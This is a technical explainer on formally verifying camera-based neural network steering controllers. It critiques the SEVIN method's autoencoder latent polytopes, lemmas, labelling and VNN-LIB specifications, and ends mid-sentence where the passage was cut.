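# Verifying image-based neural network controllers with symbolic specifications and α,β-CROWN

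## Image-based controllers and the problem of stating what they must do

An image-based controller is a neural network that takes in a camera frame and outputs a control action, such as a steering value for a car. Formally verifying such a network means proving that the action is acceptable for every frame in a stated set. The proof needs a description of the frames and a description of the acceptable actions, and for a camera, describing the frames is the hard part. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) proposes getting that description from a second neural network. Its method, SEVIN, uses α,β-CROWN for the proof, which is a general-purpose verifier (a program that proves or refutes properties of neural networks).

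### Steering from pixels

Steering by neural network goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN drove on public roads with a network of 30 hidden units, which *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) calls very small by today's standards. Later work usually starts from a design by the chip maker NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a nine-layer network with about 250,000 parameters to imitate human steering, using about 72 hours of recorded driving. The network takes one frame from a front-facing camera and outputs the inverse of the turning radius, which passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive). The human steering angle was the only training signal, with no labels for lane markings or road edges.

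The team tested the network first in a simulator, on about three hours and 100 miles of recorded driving, and then on the road. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another, and it covered ten miles of the Garden State Parkway with no intervention. Even so, the paper concludes that methods are still needed to verify the network's robustness.

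Test driving can't cover every image a camera might record. At 30 frames a second, three hours of driving produce 324,000 frames. Parameshwaran and Wang use greyscale images of 80 by 64 pixels, much smaller than most cameras deliver, yet with 256 grey levels per pixel, the number of possible frames has more than 12,000 digits. Nearly all of these are static that no camera will ever record, but the frames that look like a road are still far too numerous to test by driving. A good result on one frame also doesn't guarantee a good result on the next, since small changes to a network's input can have large effects. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) makes the general point that a test checks one specific input, not the whole set of admissible inputs.

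### What a proof would establish

Write F for the controller, x for an image, X for a set of images and A for a set of acceptable actions. The statement to prove is an input-output property:

x ∈ X ⇒ F(x) ∈ A

In words, every image in X produces an action in A. Parameshwaran and Wang give the example of left-turn images, for which the steering value should be negative. When the action is a single number and A is an interval, it is enough to find the smallest and largest values of F over X. If both lie in A, so does everything between them, which is why much of verification consists of computing bounds on a network's output.

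A single image in X whose action falls outside A is a counterexample that refutes the property, and anyone can check it by running it through the network. A verifier can show that the property holds, show that it is violated, or stop without an answer, which leaves the case undecided. Much of the literature uses SAT and UNSAT for the first two results, but not consistently. In the annual competition for these tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a specification file defines what a counterexample would look like, so "sat" means that one exists and the property is violated. Parameshwaran and Wang use "SAT" for the opposite result, a specification that is satisfied.

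A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. A verifier is complete if, for any network, it finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

A sound verifier can still fail to settle whether a property holds. Suppose, for example, that the true steering values over some set of right-bend images run from 0.05 to 0.30, and the requirement is that they never fall below zero. Computing the exact range takes a lot of computation, so verifiers commonly compute guaranteed outer limits by passing linear bounds through the layers. Limits of 0.01 and 0.35 prove the property. Limits of −0.02 and 0.41 are also correct but don't prove it, because the −0.02 may come from slack in the calculation rather than from any image.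 A complete verifier must then keep working until it settles the question, which can take longer than the time limit of a real run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that for the most popular architectures and properties the complete problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable in the worst case, and that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

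The competition's scoring shows that the field cares more about avoiding wrong answers than about solving every problem. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. α,β-CROWN took first place under those rules in 2026.

A verifier based on a sound method can still have bugs in its code. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. Rounding can cause subtler errors, because the mathematics behind many verifiers assumes exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite precision. Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples to miss the specification by a small tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input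 to meet the specification exactly, and put cases where the output misses by up to 0.0001 in a separate class. A miss that small hardly matters for a steering value. A bug that makes the verifier skip part of X is far more serious, and users can't easily notice it.

### Nobody can write down "the road bends right"

All of this assumes that the set X is given. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft taxiing down a runway, whose state is its distance from the centreline and its heading error. If the controller reads these two measurements, X is easy to state as a range for each. If it takes camera images instead, the input is 128 numbers, even after shrinking each image to 8 by 16 pixels, and X would have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway.

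In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, presented at the DATE design-automation conference in 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues described this difficulty for cars. They examined an Audi network that reads camera images and computes the vehicle's next waypoint. They wanted to show that whenever the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left. The steering condition is a simple inequality on the output, but they write that the road condition is practically impossible to express as constraints on the input variables. The lane line may be white or yellow, worn, wet, in shadow or missing, and tilting the camera by a degree moves it to different pixels.

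Bollig (2026) concludes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a network to classify animals. The same problem arises for image-based controllers, because a definition of "bends right" over pixels would already be the perception half of a steering program.

Taking X to be every possible image does not help. *CAMUS* (2019) observes that any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense and no one can describe which ones do. Cheng and colleagues report that when each pixel may take any value in its range, verification always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because they are textureless and far from anything a camera records. A requirement such as "never steer left" is also sensible only on right bends, and a controller that obeyed it on every image would be faulty.

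### The norm ball

There is one kind of image set that anyone can write down. Take a real frame x₀ and allow every image within a distance δ of it:

B(x₀, δ) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ }

This is a norm ball, usually defined with the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel. With brightness running from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.02, the ball contains every frame in which no pixel differs from its value in x₀ by more than 0.02. For an 80-by-64 frame, that gives 5,120 pairs of simple inequalities, a form of input set that verifiers accept. Local robustness means that every image in the ball gets an acceptable action, and according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), the field still focuses mainly on robustness properties.

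Local robustness is worth proving because it rules out a real failure, in which a change too faint for a person to notice flips the output. But the ball contains little of use beyond near-copies of one image. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on blank backgrounds, which are much simpler than images of roads. Neighbourhoods around the training images covered 0% of the test images. In one example, an altered image only 0.2 away from a training image of a 1 is classified as an 8, so any ball that a verifier can prove correct around that training image must have a radius smaller than 0.2. An ordinary unseen 1 whose closest training image is that same one is more than 0.2 away, so the ball can't include it.

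For driving, a ball around an image is a set one can write down, but it doesn't match the set of images one wants to verify, partly because of geometry. Shifting a white lane line one pixel sideways on dark asphalt changes some pixels by nearly their full range, though any driver would see the same scene. A ball that includes the shifted frame needs a radius close to 1. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around any image already contains a uniformly grey frame, for which no steering value is right. Katz and colleagues similarly object that noise-based checks miss changes of lighting and skid marks on the runway.

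### Using a model in place of a definition

Several groups have used a model in place of the missing definition. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the condition "bends right" from the late layers of the driving network, then checked whether the classifier could detect a right bend while the driving network gave a bad output. They proved that the Audi network's suggested direction is never far left on a right bend, but could not prove that it is never straight ahead. The proof assumes that the late-layer values stay within the range observed in training, which a monitor has to check while the car drives. The guarantee is also only statistical, because the classifier can miss right bends and the proof does not cover the ones it misses.

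Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, instead wrote the geometry of a pinhole camera as a neural network with hand-set weights. That camera model contains no learned approximation, but its scene is only a runway drawn as two line segments in black and white, and no such formula exists for a city street. Katz and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading plus two extra numbers for other variation, and connected its output to the controller's input. The verifier then works on four numbers instead of 128 pixels, but the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) identifies this as the obvious limitation of the whole approach, because the guarantee is only as good as the network inside the specification.

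### SEVIN in outline

SEVIN belongs to this last family and uses an autoencoder as the model. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder E turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder D turns the code back into an image as close as possible to the original. Because the code is much shorter than the image, it can hold only what varies most from frame to frame, such as the position and curve of the lane lines. The space of all codes is called the latent space. Parameshwaran and Wang use a variational autoencoder, which is also trained to give similar images nearby codes. It reduces each image from 5,120 pixels to a code of eight numbers.

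The method then runs as follows.

1. Train the autoencoder on camera frames from a driving simulator, each recorded together with its steering action.
2. Sort the codes by the steering action that goes with their images, and enclose each group in a region of the latent space, a latent polytope. One region might hold the codes of frames that go with steering right.
3. State the requirement for that region. A safety specification forbids the wrong sign, so for the right-hand region the steering value must not fall below zero. A performance specification sets a band, for example 0.1 to 0.4.
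4. Join the decoder to the controller. The composed network H(z) = F(D(z)) takes an eight-number code z and returns a steering value.
5. Run α,β-CROWN to compute guaranteed limits on H over the whole region, and compare them with the requirement.

The region is continuous, so step 5 covers infinitely many codes that no recorded frame produced. The condition "the road bends right" has also become "frames that go with steering right", which can be computed but is not quite the same condition.

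Parameshwaran and Wang, both at Clemson University, presented SEVIN at the ICCPS conference on cyber-physical systems in May 2025. They claim that it is scalable and interpretable, and that robustness checks fit into the same framework. The verifier searches over an input some 600 times smaller than the image, and they report much shorter running times than for checks on raw pixels. The drawback is that the composed network has many more layers than the controller alone, and worst-case verification time depends on the number of non-linear units in the network. By interpretable, they mean that a person can follow the link between the specification, the input region and the output. This is a modest sense of the word, because each region has a steering label but the eight numbers themselves need not mean anything to a reader. To check robustness, they add brightened, darkened or motion-blurred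 copies of the frames, retrain the autoencoder, and repeat the remaining steps.

Katz and colleagues, whom the SEVIN paper cites, had joined an image generator to a controller before SEVIN did so in 2025. Their method starts from the aircraft's position and heading and aims to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway over time, a closed-loop property. SEVIN instead starts from groups of images that share a range of steering actions, and proves limits on the action for one frame at a time.

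## Building the input set from a latent space divided by control action

SEVIN builds its input sets from driving data recorded in the CARLA simulator, where the autopilot steered a car around a custom track and supplied the steering values. Parameshwaran and Wang cropped the camera frames to little more than the lane markings. This keeps scenery out of the autoencoder's eight-number codes and makes the codes for different steering actions easier to tell apart. The autoencoder and the controller used the same dataset, with 70% of the frames for training and 30% for validation, so neither was trained on situations that never came up on the track.

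### The autoencoder and its loss

A plain autoencoder is not trained to arrange its codes in an orderly way. A code halfway between those of two real frames may decode to noise, which would defeat a method meant to verify everything in between. A variational autoencoder reduces this risk. Its encoder turns an image into a small cloud of codes, and the decoder must rebuild the image from any code in the cloud. Training also pulls the clouds towards a reference distribution called the prior, which keeps them close together with fewer gaps.

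The usual prior is a single Gaussian, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. Parameshwaran and Wang use a weighted sum of K = 16 Gaussians in eight dimensions:

p(z) = Σₖ sₖ N(z | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here μₖ is the centre of component k, the matrix Σₖ describes its spread, and the weights sₖ add up to 1. A mixture suits data that form several clusters, as frames from bends and straights might. The 16 components do not correspond to steering values, which are used only after training.

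For each of 16 components and 8 latent dimensions, the encoder outputs a mean, a log-variance and a weight, which makes 3 × 16 × 8 = 384 numbers per image. Every step after training uses E(x) as a single code of eight numbers, but the paper doesn't explain how the 384 numbers are reduced to eight. The code could be the mean of the component with the largest weight. It could also be drawn at random, but then the same frame would get a different code on every run.

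Training minimises this loss:

L = MSE(x, x̂) + β Σₖ D_KL[ q(z | x, k) ‖ p(z, k) ]

The first term, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the pixels of the image x and its reconstruction x̂. It is lower when the code keeps enough information to reconstruct the image.

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. It compares q(z | x, k), the cloud that the encoder assigns to the image under component k, with that component of the prior. For two Gaussians without correlations between dimensions, the divergence is a sum over the dimensions of

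½ [ log(σₚ²/σ_q²) + (σ_q² + (m_q − mₚ)²)/σₚ² − 1 ]

where m and σ are the centre and standard deviation of the cloud (q) and of the prior component (p). If the cloud's centre moves one prior standard deviation away along one dimension, the divergence rises by ½. If the cloud shrinks towards a point, the logarithm grows without limit, and this keeps the encoder from turning the clouds back into single points.

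The factor β, here 0.01, balances sharp reconstructions against a latent space that stays close to the prior. According to *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017), a model with β far below 1 behaves much like a plain autoencoder, with accurate images but codes that the prior constrains only weakly. Whether this applies to SEVIN's 0.01 depends on how the reconstruction error is computed. The standard formula sums the error over all pixels, while a mean squared error divides that sum by the number of pixels. If the mean runs over all 5,120 pixels, then 0.01 corresponds to 0.01 × 5,120 / 2, or about 26, in the standard formula with unit pixel variance, which would pull the codes strongly towards the prior. The published value therefore does not show how closely the codes follow the prior, and Parameshwaran and Wang report no measurement of this, although they rely on a close match later when they sample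 codes from the prior.

The SEVIN paper attributes its loss to Dilokthanakul, Mediano and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Unsupervised Clustering with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, but the two formulas differ. The original weights each component's divergence by the probability that the image belongs to that component, and it has two further terms for the model's other hidden variables. SEVIN's formula counts all 16 components equally for every image, even those unrelated to it. Dilokthanakul and colleagues also found that their model could merge all its clusters into one that carried no information about the classes. They traced this to one of the two extra terms and prevented it by holding that term constant until it passed a threshold. SEVIN's loss lacks the term, so it may not have the same problem, but a prior with 16 components doesn't guarantee 16 distinct clusters after training.

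### From labelled codes to a polytope

After training, each code is labelled with the steering value of its frame. Aᵢ denotes one set of steering values, such as those from 0.1 to 0.4, and Zᵢ denotes the codes whose actions fall in that set. Parameshwaran and Wang plot the codes with t-SNE, a technique that reduces the eight dimensions to two while keeping neighbours together, and codes with similar actions form visible clusters. The plot doesn't show a cluster's shape in eight dimensions, though, because t-SNE distorts distances.

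So far Zᵢ is a scatter of separate points, and the verifier needs a continuous region. Parameshwaran and Wang take n codes from the group, all within two standard deviations of the group's mean, and form their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points:

Cᵢ = { Σⱼ λⱼzⱼ : λⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ λⱼ = 1 }

The convex hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. The method finds the hull's corners with Quickhull, a standard algorithm that starts from a small hull (nine points in eight dimensions) and looks for the point farthest outside one of its faces. It extends the hull to that point, discards every point now inside, and repeats until no points are left outside. In eight dimensions, the number of faces can grow with the fourth power of the number of points, so a hull can be unwieldy for a verifier even though its definition fits on one line.

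The sampling step doesn't work as described. Parameshwaran and Wang write that they draw the n codes from the prior and ensure that each one belongs to Zᵢ. But Zᵢ is a finite list of encoded frames, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of matching a listed code. Their formula for the hull uses encoded frames, zⱼ = E(xⱼ), so the simplest repair is to encode n frames chosen from the group instead of sampling from the prior. Another repair is to draw codes from the prior, decode them, run the controller on the results and keep the codes whose output lies in Aᵢ. The two repairs give different polytopes, and the second polytope can include codes far from that of any recorded frame.

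The last step enlarges the hull so that it also takes in slight variations and edge cases. It uses a Minkowski sum, which adds every vector of one set to every vector of another. The second set is a ball of radius ε around the origin:

C̃ᵢ = { c + r : c ∈ Cᵢ, ‖r‖ ≤ ε }

Expanding a polytope by ε in every direction moves each face outward by ε and rounds the corners, so the result is no longer a polytope and has no finite list of vertices for Quickhull to find. The paper's worked example describes moving the vertices outward instead, which gives a smaller set. If each corner of a square moves outward by 0.05 along its diagonal, the sides move by only 0.035. For an eight-dimensional cube, the same corner movement shifts the faces by only 0.018, so the margin over most of the surface can be about a third of the margin at the corners.

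### The paper's worked example

Example 2 in the paper builds a region for gentle right turns. The target set is A₁ = [0.02, 0.20], and A₂ holds all other steering values. Parameshwaran and Wang sample 1,000 codes with labels in A₁, run Quickhull to find the boundary vertices, and extend these outward with ε = 0.05. The extended polytope becomes the verifier's input set.

The paper illustrates the example in two dimensions, where 1,000 points are plenty. A grid of that many points would have about 32 per axis in two dimensions, but only about 2.4 per axis in the eight dimensions of the actual latent space. Most of the polytope is then far from any sampled code, and the decoder's output there depends on how it interpolates. The paper doesn't give the spread of the codes, so it's unclear whether the margin of 0.05 is generous or negligible. If the codes have a standard deviation of 1 along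 each axis, the margin is a twentieth of that.

Neighbouring regions probably also overlap. A frame with a steering value of 0.019 looks almost the same as one with 0.021, so their codes lie close together, but the first frame belongs to A₂ and the second to A₁. After the enlargement, each region is likely to contain codes from the other. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the polytopes as a partition of the latent space, and they don't report whether any overlap. A code in an overlap would have to satisfy the requirements of both regions. When two bands meet at a single value, such as 0.1, both requirements can hold only if the controller outputs exactly 0.1 throughout the overlap.

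### How much of a group lies within two standard deviations

The restriction to two standard deviations sounds generous, because in one dimension that range holds about 95% of a Gaussian. In eight dimensions it holds far less. Take a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and let r be the distance from its centre. A shell of radius r in eight dimensions has an area proportional to r⁷, and the density falls off as e^(−r²/2). Once the total is scaled to 1, the share within distance 2 is

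P(r ≤ 2) = (1/48) ∫₀² r⁷ e^(−r²/2) dr

Substituting u = r²/2 turns this into

P = (1/6) ∫₀² u³ e^(−u) du = 1 − e^(−2) (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3) ≈ 0.143

So the ball holds about 14% of the distribution. *Confidence Analysis of Standard Deviational Ellipse and Its Extension* (Wang, Shi and Miao, 2015) tabulates the same calculation for up to ten dimensions, and the share falls quickly as the dimension increases.

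| Dimensions | Within 2 standard deviations | Within 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 86% | 99% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% |
| 6 | 32% | 83% |
| 8 | 14% | 66% |

In eight dimensions, a ball around the centre needs a radius of 3.94 standard deviations to hold 95% of codes. Density is highest at the centre, but there is so little volume there that the most common distance from it is √7, or about 2.6 standard deviations. A ball with a radius smaller than this misses most codes. For any fixed radius, the share of codes inside the ball falls towards zero as dimensions are added, as *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores* proves for test scores.

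Parameshwaran and Wang acknowledge that their hull under-approximates the region for its action set, and write that a larger n improves the coverage. More samples fill out the ball but never extend the hull beyond it. The enlargement adds little, since with a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 0.05 raises the limit from 14% to 16%.

The proof of Lemma 2 uses the condition ‖zⱼ − μ‖ ≤ 2σ, which describes a ball, but the paper never defines σ for eight-dimensional codes. The 14% figure takes σ to be the standard deviation along one axis, which is the most direct reading of the formula. If σ were instead the typical distance of a code from the mean, which is about 2.8 times larger, the ball would hold nearly all the codes. If the limit applied to each coordinate separately, the region would be a box holding 0.954⁸, or about 69%, of them.

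A real group of codes isn't a single Gaussian either. Parameshwaran and Wang chose a mixture because the data may have several clusters. The mean of a group with two clusters can fall in the empty space between them, so a ball around that mean might contain almost no real codes. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that their ellipses can mislead when the data have several peaks. It would be easy to count the share of each group's frames whose codes lie inside the polytope, which would replace these calculations with a measurement.

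### Lemma 1 and the probability of a finite set

Two lemmas are meant to justify treating a polytope as the set of images that go with an action. Lemma 1 is the claim that for every action a in the action set, a draw from the prior has a positive probability of giving a code paired with a. In the proof, Parameshwaran and Wang collect the codes of all images with action a into a set Z_a, note that it isn't empty, and conclude that

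p(z ∈ Z_a) = ∫ p(z) dz > 0, taken over Z_a

But the dataset is finite, so Z_a is a finite set of points. Points have no volume, so the integral of a density over Z_a is zero. A finite dataset also can't contain an image for each of the infinitely many steering values in an interval.

Replacing each code with a small ball around it makes the probability positive, because a Gaussian mixture has positive density everywhere. But this argument works for any labels. It would still hold if the steering values were shuffled at random among the frames, so that half the left bends carried right-turn labels. It therefore can't justify sampling new codes and treating the action value as their label, which is how Parameshwaran and Wang use the lemma.

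A sound version of the lemma needs a link between codes and actions, which the composed network H(z) = F(D(z)) provides. Because H is continuous, if its output at some code lies strictly inside Aᵢ, then its output stays inside Aᵢ throughout some small ball around that code. The prior gives this ball a positive probability, but the lemma doesn't give the ball's size. It also concerns the controller's action on the decoded image, which may differ from the correct action for the road.

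### Lemma 2 and blends of codes

Lemma 2 is a much stronger claim, that every code in the polytope decodes to an image paired with an action in Aᵢ. To prove it, Parameshwaran and Wang write a code in the polytope as a weighted average of sampled codes, each with an action in Aᵢ. They conclude that the decoded image also goes with an action in Aᵢ because the decoder is continuous and Aᵢ is a continuous set of actions. But continuity only guarantees that codes very close together decode to similar images. It doesn't guarantee anything about a blend of two codes that are far apart, so the conclusion is supported only by the assumption that blending preserves the action.

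"Paired with" could mean two things in Lemma 2. If it means that the controller outputs an action in Aᵢ, then the lemma states the same property that SEVIN uses α,β-CROWN to check, and proving it would make the verifier unnecessary. A safety argument needs the other meaning, that an action in Aᵢ is the right one for the decoded image. In that case, the lemma is a claim about what generated images mean, and no later step of the method checks it.

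A₂ from the worked example shows why the lemma needs Aᵢ to be at least an interval. A₂ contains both left turns and sharp right turns. Along a straight line from a code where H gives −0.3 to one where it gives 0.3, the output has to pass through every value in between, including those from 0.02 to 0.20, which A₂ excludes. The paper's phrase "continuous action set" presumably rules out such a case.

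An interval isn't enough, though. Suppose that the latent space has two dimensions and that the correct steering value for a decoded image is

a(z₁, z₂) = 0.3z₁² + 0.1z₂ − 0.1

The table gives this value at 15 codes.

| | z₁ = −1 | z₁ = −0.5 | z₁ = 0 | z₁ = 0.5 | z₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ = 2 | 0.400 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.400 |
| z₂ = 1 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.000 | 0.075 | 0.300 |
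| z₂ = 0 | 0.200 | −0.025 | −0.100 | −0.025 | 0.200 |

The codes whose correct action is from 0.1 to 0.4 form an arch, made up of the top row and the two outer columns. Their convex hull also includes the opening under the arch. At the bottom left and bottom right, the correct action is 0.2, a right turn. The code halfway between them is therefore in the hull too, although its correct action is −0.1, a left turn.

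The formula is invented, but the autoencoder's training doesn't rule out shapes like this. Two right-bend frames may have their lane lines in different places, and the average of their codes might decode to one line in between, to two faint lines, or to something that isn't a road. The loss doesn't constrain how that average decodes unless it falls near the code of a real frame.

A gap in the arch can cause a false violation or a false pass. If a controller that steers correctly outputs −0.1 at the middle code, the verifier reports a violation and the user searches for a nonexistent fault. If a controller outputs 0.2 throughout the hull, it passes even though it steers right on an image that calls for left. The false pass is worse because it gives the user no reason to investigate.

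How often real latent spaces behave this badly is an empirical question. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) provides some encouraging evidence. It measures the shape of class regions inside networks for images, audio, text, human movement and medical images, and finds approximate convexity in all of them, which generally increased when a network was fine-tuned for its task. It also notes that a deep network can represent regions that are non-convex or in separate pieces. The findings apply only loosely to bands of steering values in an autoencoder's latent space, because the regions studied belong to classes, such as object types, in networks trained for recognition. Approximate convexity also can't establish Lemma 2, which is a claim about every code in the hull.

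Tětková and colleagues take two points that the network puts in the same class, feed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them through the remaining layers, and count how many keep the class. This test would be easy to adapt to SEVIN by decoding evenly spaced blends of same-action codes. A person, or a separate lane detector, could then judge which way the road goes in the decoded images. Running the controller on them would add little, since the verifier already covers every blend. Their judgments wouldn't prove the lemma, but a few bad blends would be enough to refute it.

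### Whose action is the label?

The remaining difficulty is a single symbol in the definition of the groups. In most of the paper, the label of a frame is the steering value that the simulator's autopilot recorded. When Parameshwaran and Wang define the images from which they build a polytope, however, they write

Xᵢ = { x ∈ X : F(x) ∈ Aᵢ }

F is the controller under test. Read literally, this groups the frames by the action the controller outputs for each one, and the proof of Lemma 1 defines its set of codes the same way.

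With recorded labels, the right-turn region is built from frames on which the autopilot steered right. Checking that the controller also steers right throughout that region tests its correctness, to the extent that the autopilot is a good driver. If the labels come from the controller F instead, the region is built from frames on which F itself steers right, so the verifier tests only F's self-consistency, by checking whether it also steers right between those frames.

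Under the literal definition, a broken controller can pass every test. If F outputs 0.2 for every image, every frame belongs to the band from 0.1 to 0.4. The output over the hull is then 0.2 everywhere, so that band's specification holds. The other bands have no frames, so their specifications hold trivially. A controller that confuses left with right can also pass, because the frames it labels as right turns are the left bends, where it steers right. With recorded labels, both controllers would fail on left bends.

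Checking self-consistency is still somewhat useful, because it could reveal a controller whose output jumps unexpectedly between similar images. But the literal definition makes even that check easier to pass. Before enlargement, each corner of the hull is the code of a frame on which F already gives an acceptable action. If the autoencoder works well, the decoder returns a near copy of that frame, so the corner should also satisfy the specification unless the action is close to the edge of the band.

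Parameshwaran and Wang probably meant the recorded labels. They add brightened and blurred frames, arguing that the change affects only the image and not its control action. That is true of a saved autopilot value, but F may well give a different output on a darker image. They also compare two controllers. Under the literal definition, each controller would have its own groups and polytopes, so the two would be tested on different input sets.

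The formula also appears, with the same two lemmas, in the earlier version, *Scalable and Explainable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025), so it isn't a slip from the final edit. The published paper doesn't link to code, and there seems to be no public repository, erratum or reply showing which labels the experiments used. If they used the recorded labels, correcting the definition only requires replacing F(x) with the autopilot's action. If they used the controller's own outputs, the polytopes need to be rebuilt and the verifier rerun.

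## Writing the safety and performance specifications

A polytope defines only the input part of a specification. For the output part, a person must choose which steering values the controller may give for the codes in that polytope. Parameshwaran and Wang write both parts in a notation based on temporal logic and then adopt VNN-LIB, a standard file format for describing the neural network properties that a verifier should check.

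### Temporal logic without time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states, such as the successive moments of a drive. Its formulas combine simple statements about inputs or outputs using "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators that refer to time.

| Operator | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | φ is true at the next step |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | until | φ₁ stays true until a step at which φ₂ is true |
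| ◇φ = true U φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
| □φ = ¬◇¬φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step |

Using the operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), the bounded-recovery requirement can be written as □(on the line → ◇ centred), which means that whenever the car touches the lane line, it later returns to the middle of the lane. The formula is useful only over several time steps, because the car needs time to move from the line to the middle.

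The example that Parameshwaran and Wang give has only one moment:

φ := □( {F_min, F_max} ∈ A_left )

F_min and F_max are the smallest and largest steering values over the whole set of left-turn images. Because both are fixed numbers, a statement φ about them has the same truth value at every step, so "always φ" (□φ) and "eventually φ" both mean the same as φ.

The specifications in the experiments replace the formula's box ("always") with "for all" (∀), which ranges over images. The box could also be read as ranging over time, so that at every step of a drive, a left-turn image leads to a left-turn action. This already follows if every image in the set gets an acceptable action, because the controller processes one frame at a time and has no memory. The temporal reading also doesn't guarantee anything about which image comes next.

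### Five specifications from one template

Parameshwaran and Wang list "synthesized" specifications among their contributions, and a person does most of the work of producing them. That person picks a range of steering values, the recorded data determine the matching polytope, and both go into a template: for every code in this polytope, the output stays in this range. No step mines requirements from the data, although "synthesized" in formal methods often means that a program generates something automatically.

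The template gives two safety specifications and three performance specifications. The last column states what a counterexample would look like.

| | Codes from frames with steering | Requirement on H(z) | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁, safety | negative (left) | H(z) ≤ 0 | H(z) > 0 |
| φ₂, safety | positive (right) | H(z) ≥ 0 | H(z) < 0 |
| φ₃, performance | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.4 ≤ H(z) ≤ −0.1 | H(z) < −0.4 or H(z) > −0.1 |
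| φ₄, performance | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.1 | H(z) < −0.1 or H(z) > 0.1 |
| φ₅, performance | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.4 | H(z) < 0.1 or H(z) > 0.4 |

The paper doesn't explain the choice of 0.1 and 0.4. Steering values beyond 0.4 in either direction have no performance band, so only the sign specifications apply to them.

As worded in the paper, the safety requirement is that the controller predicts a right turn whenever the image indicates one, but the formula is weaker because it also allows zero. A controller that outputs 0 for every image fails only φ₃ and φ₅. It satisfies φ₁, φ₂ and φ₄, although it would leave the road at the first bend. The safety specifications also set no upper limit on steering, so full right lock on a gentle right bend satisfies φ₂. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues could rule out that the Audi network would steer far left on a right bend, but not that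 it would drive straight on.

The template also works only when the acceptable values form a single interval, because it tests only the minimum and maximum of H. With a set such as A₂ from the paper's worked example, the minimum and maximum could both be acceptable while values between them are not. All five tested specifications use intervals, so they avoid this problem.

### One specification as a file

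The paper does not include a VNN-LIB file. The example below expresses φ₅ in the syntax of VNN-LIB 2.0, the current version, and its first line gives the version number. The limits on the codes are invented.

```
1  (declare-network H
2    (declare-input Z real [1,8])
3    (declare-output steer real [1,1]))
4  (assert (>= Z[0,0] -1.0))
5  (assert (<= Z[0,0] 0.5))
6  (assert (<= (+ Z[0,0] (* 2.0 Z[0,1])) 1.2))
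7  (assert (or (< steer[0,0] 0.1) (> steer[0,0] 0.4)))
```

Lines 1 to 3 declare a network with eight inputs and one output. The names are arbitrary, and the user links them to a model file when calling the verifier. The word `real` lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers, although the network runs in finite precision. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the file's author must explicitly allow this, because rounding may make the result wrong.

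Lines 4 and 5 bound the first of the eight code numbers. Indexing starts at zero, so the other seven are Z[0,1] to Z[0,7], and each needs its own pair of lines. Together, the pairs describe a box. Line 6 cuts off part of that box along a sloping face, and a polytope needs one such line for every face that isn't aligned with the axes.

The polytope's sloping faces may make it hard to pass to the verifier. Parameshwaran and Wang describe VNN-LIB as setting bounds on each input, which suggests a box, and they don't explain how they passed a polytope to the verifier. A proof over a box that encloses the polytope also covers the polytope, but the box can be far larger. In eight dimensions, a ball fills only 1.6% of the smallest cube around it. The part of the box outside the polytope may contain codes for very different steering actions, for which the specification should fail.

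There is a way to keep the box and still check only the polytope. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, describe α,β-CROWN as proving statements of the form f(x) > 0 over a box, and they turn logical conditions into such a function. The minimum of two quantities is positive when both are, so it expresses "and", while the maximum expresses "or". If gᵢ(z) > 0 means that z lies beyond face i, then φ₅ becomes

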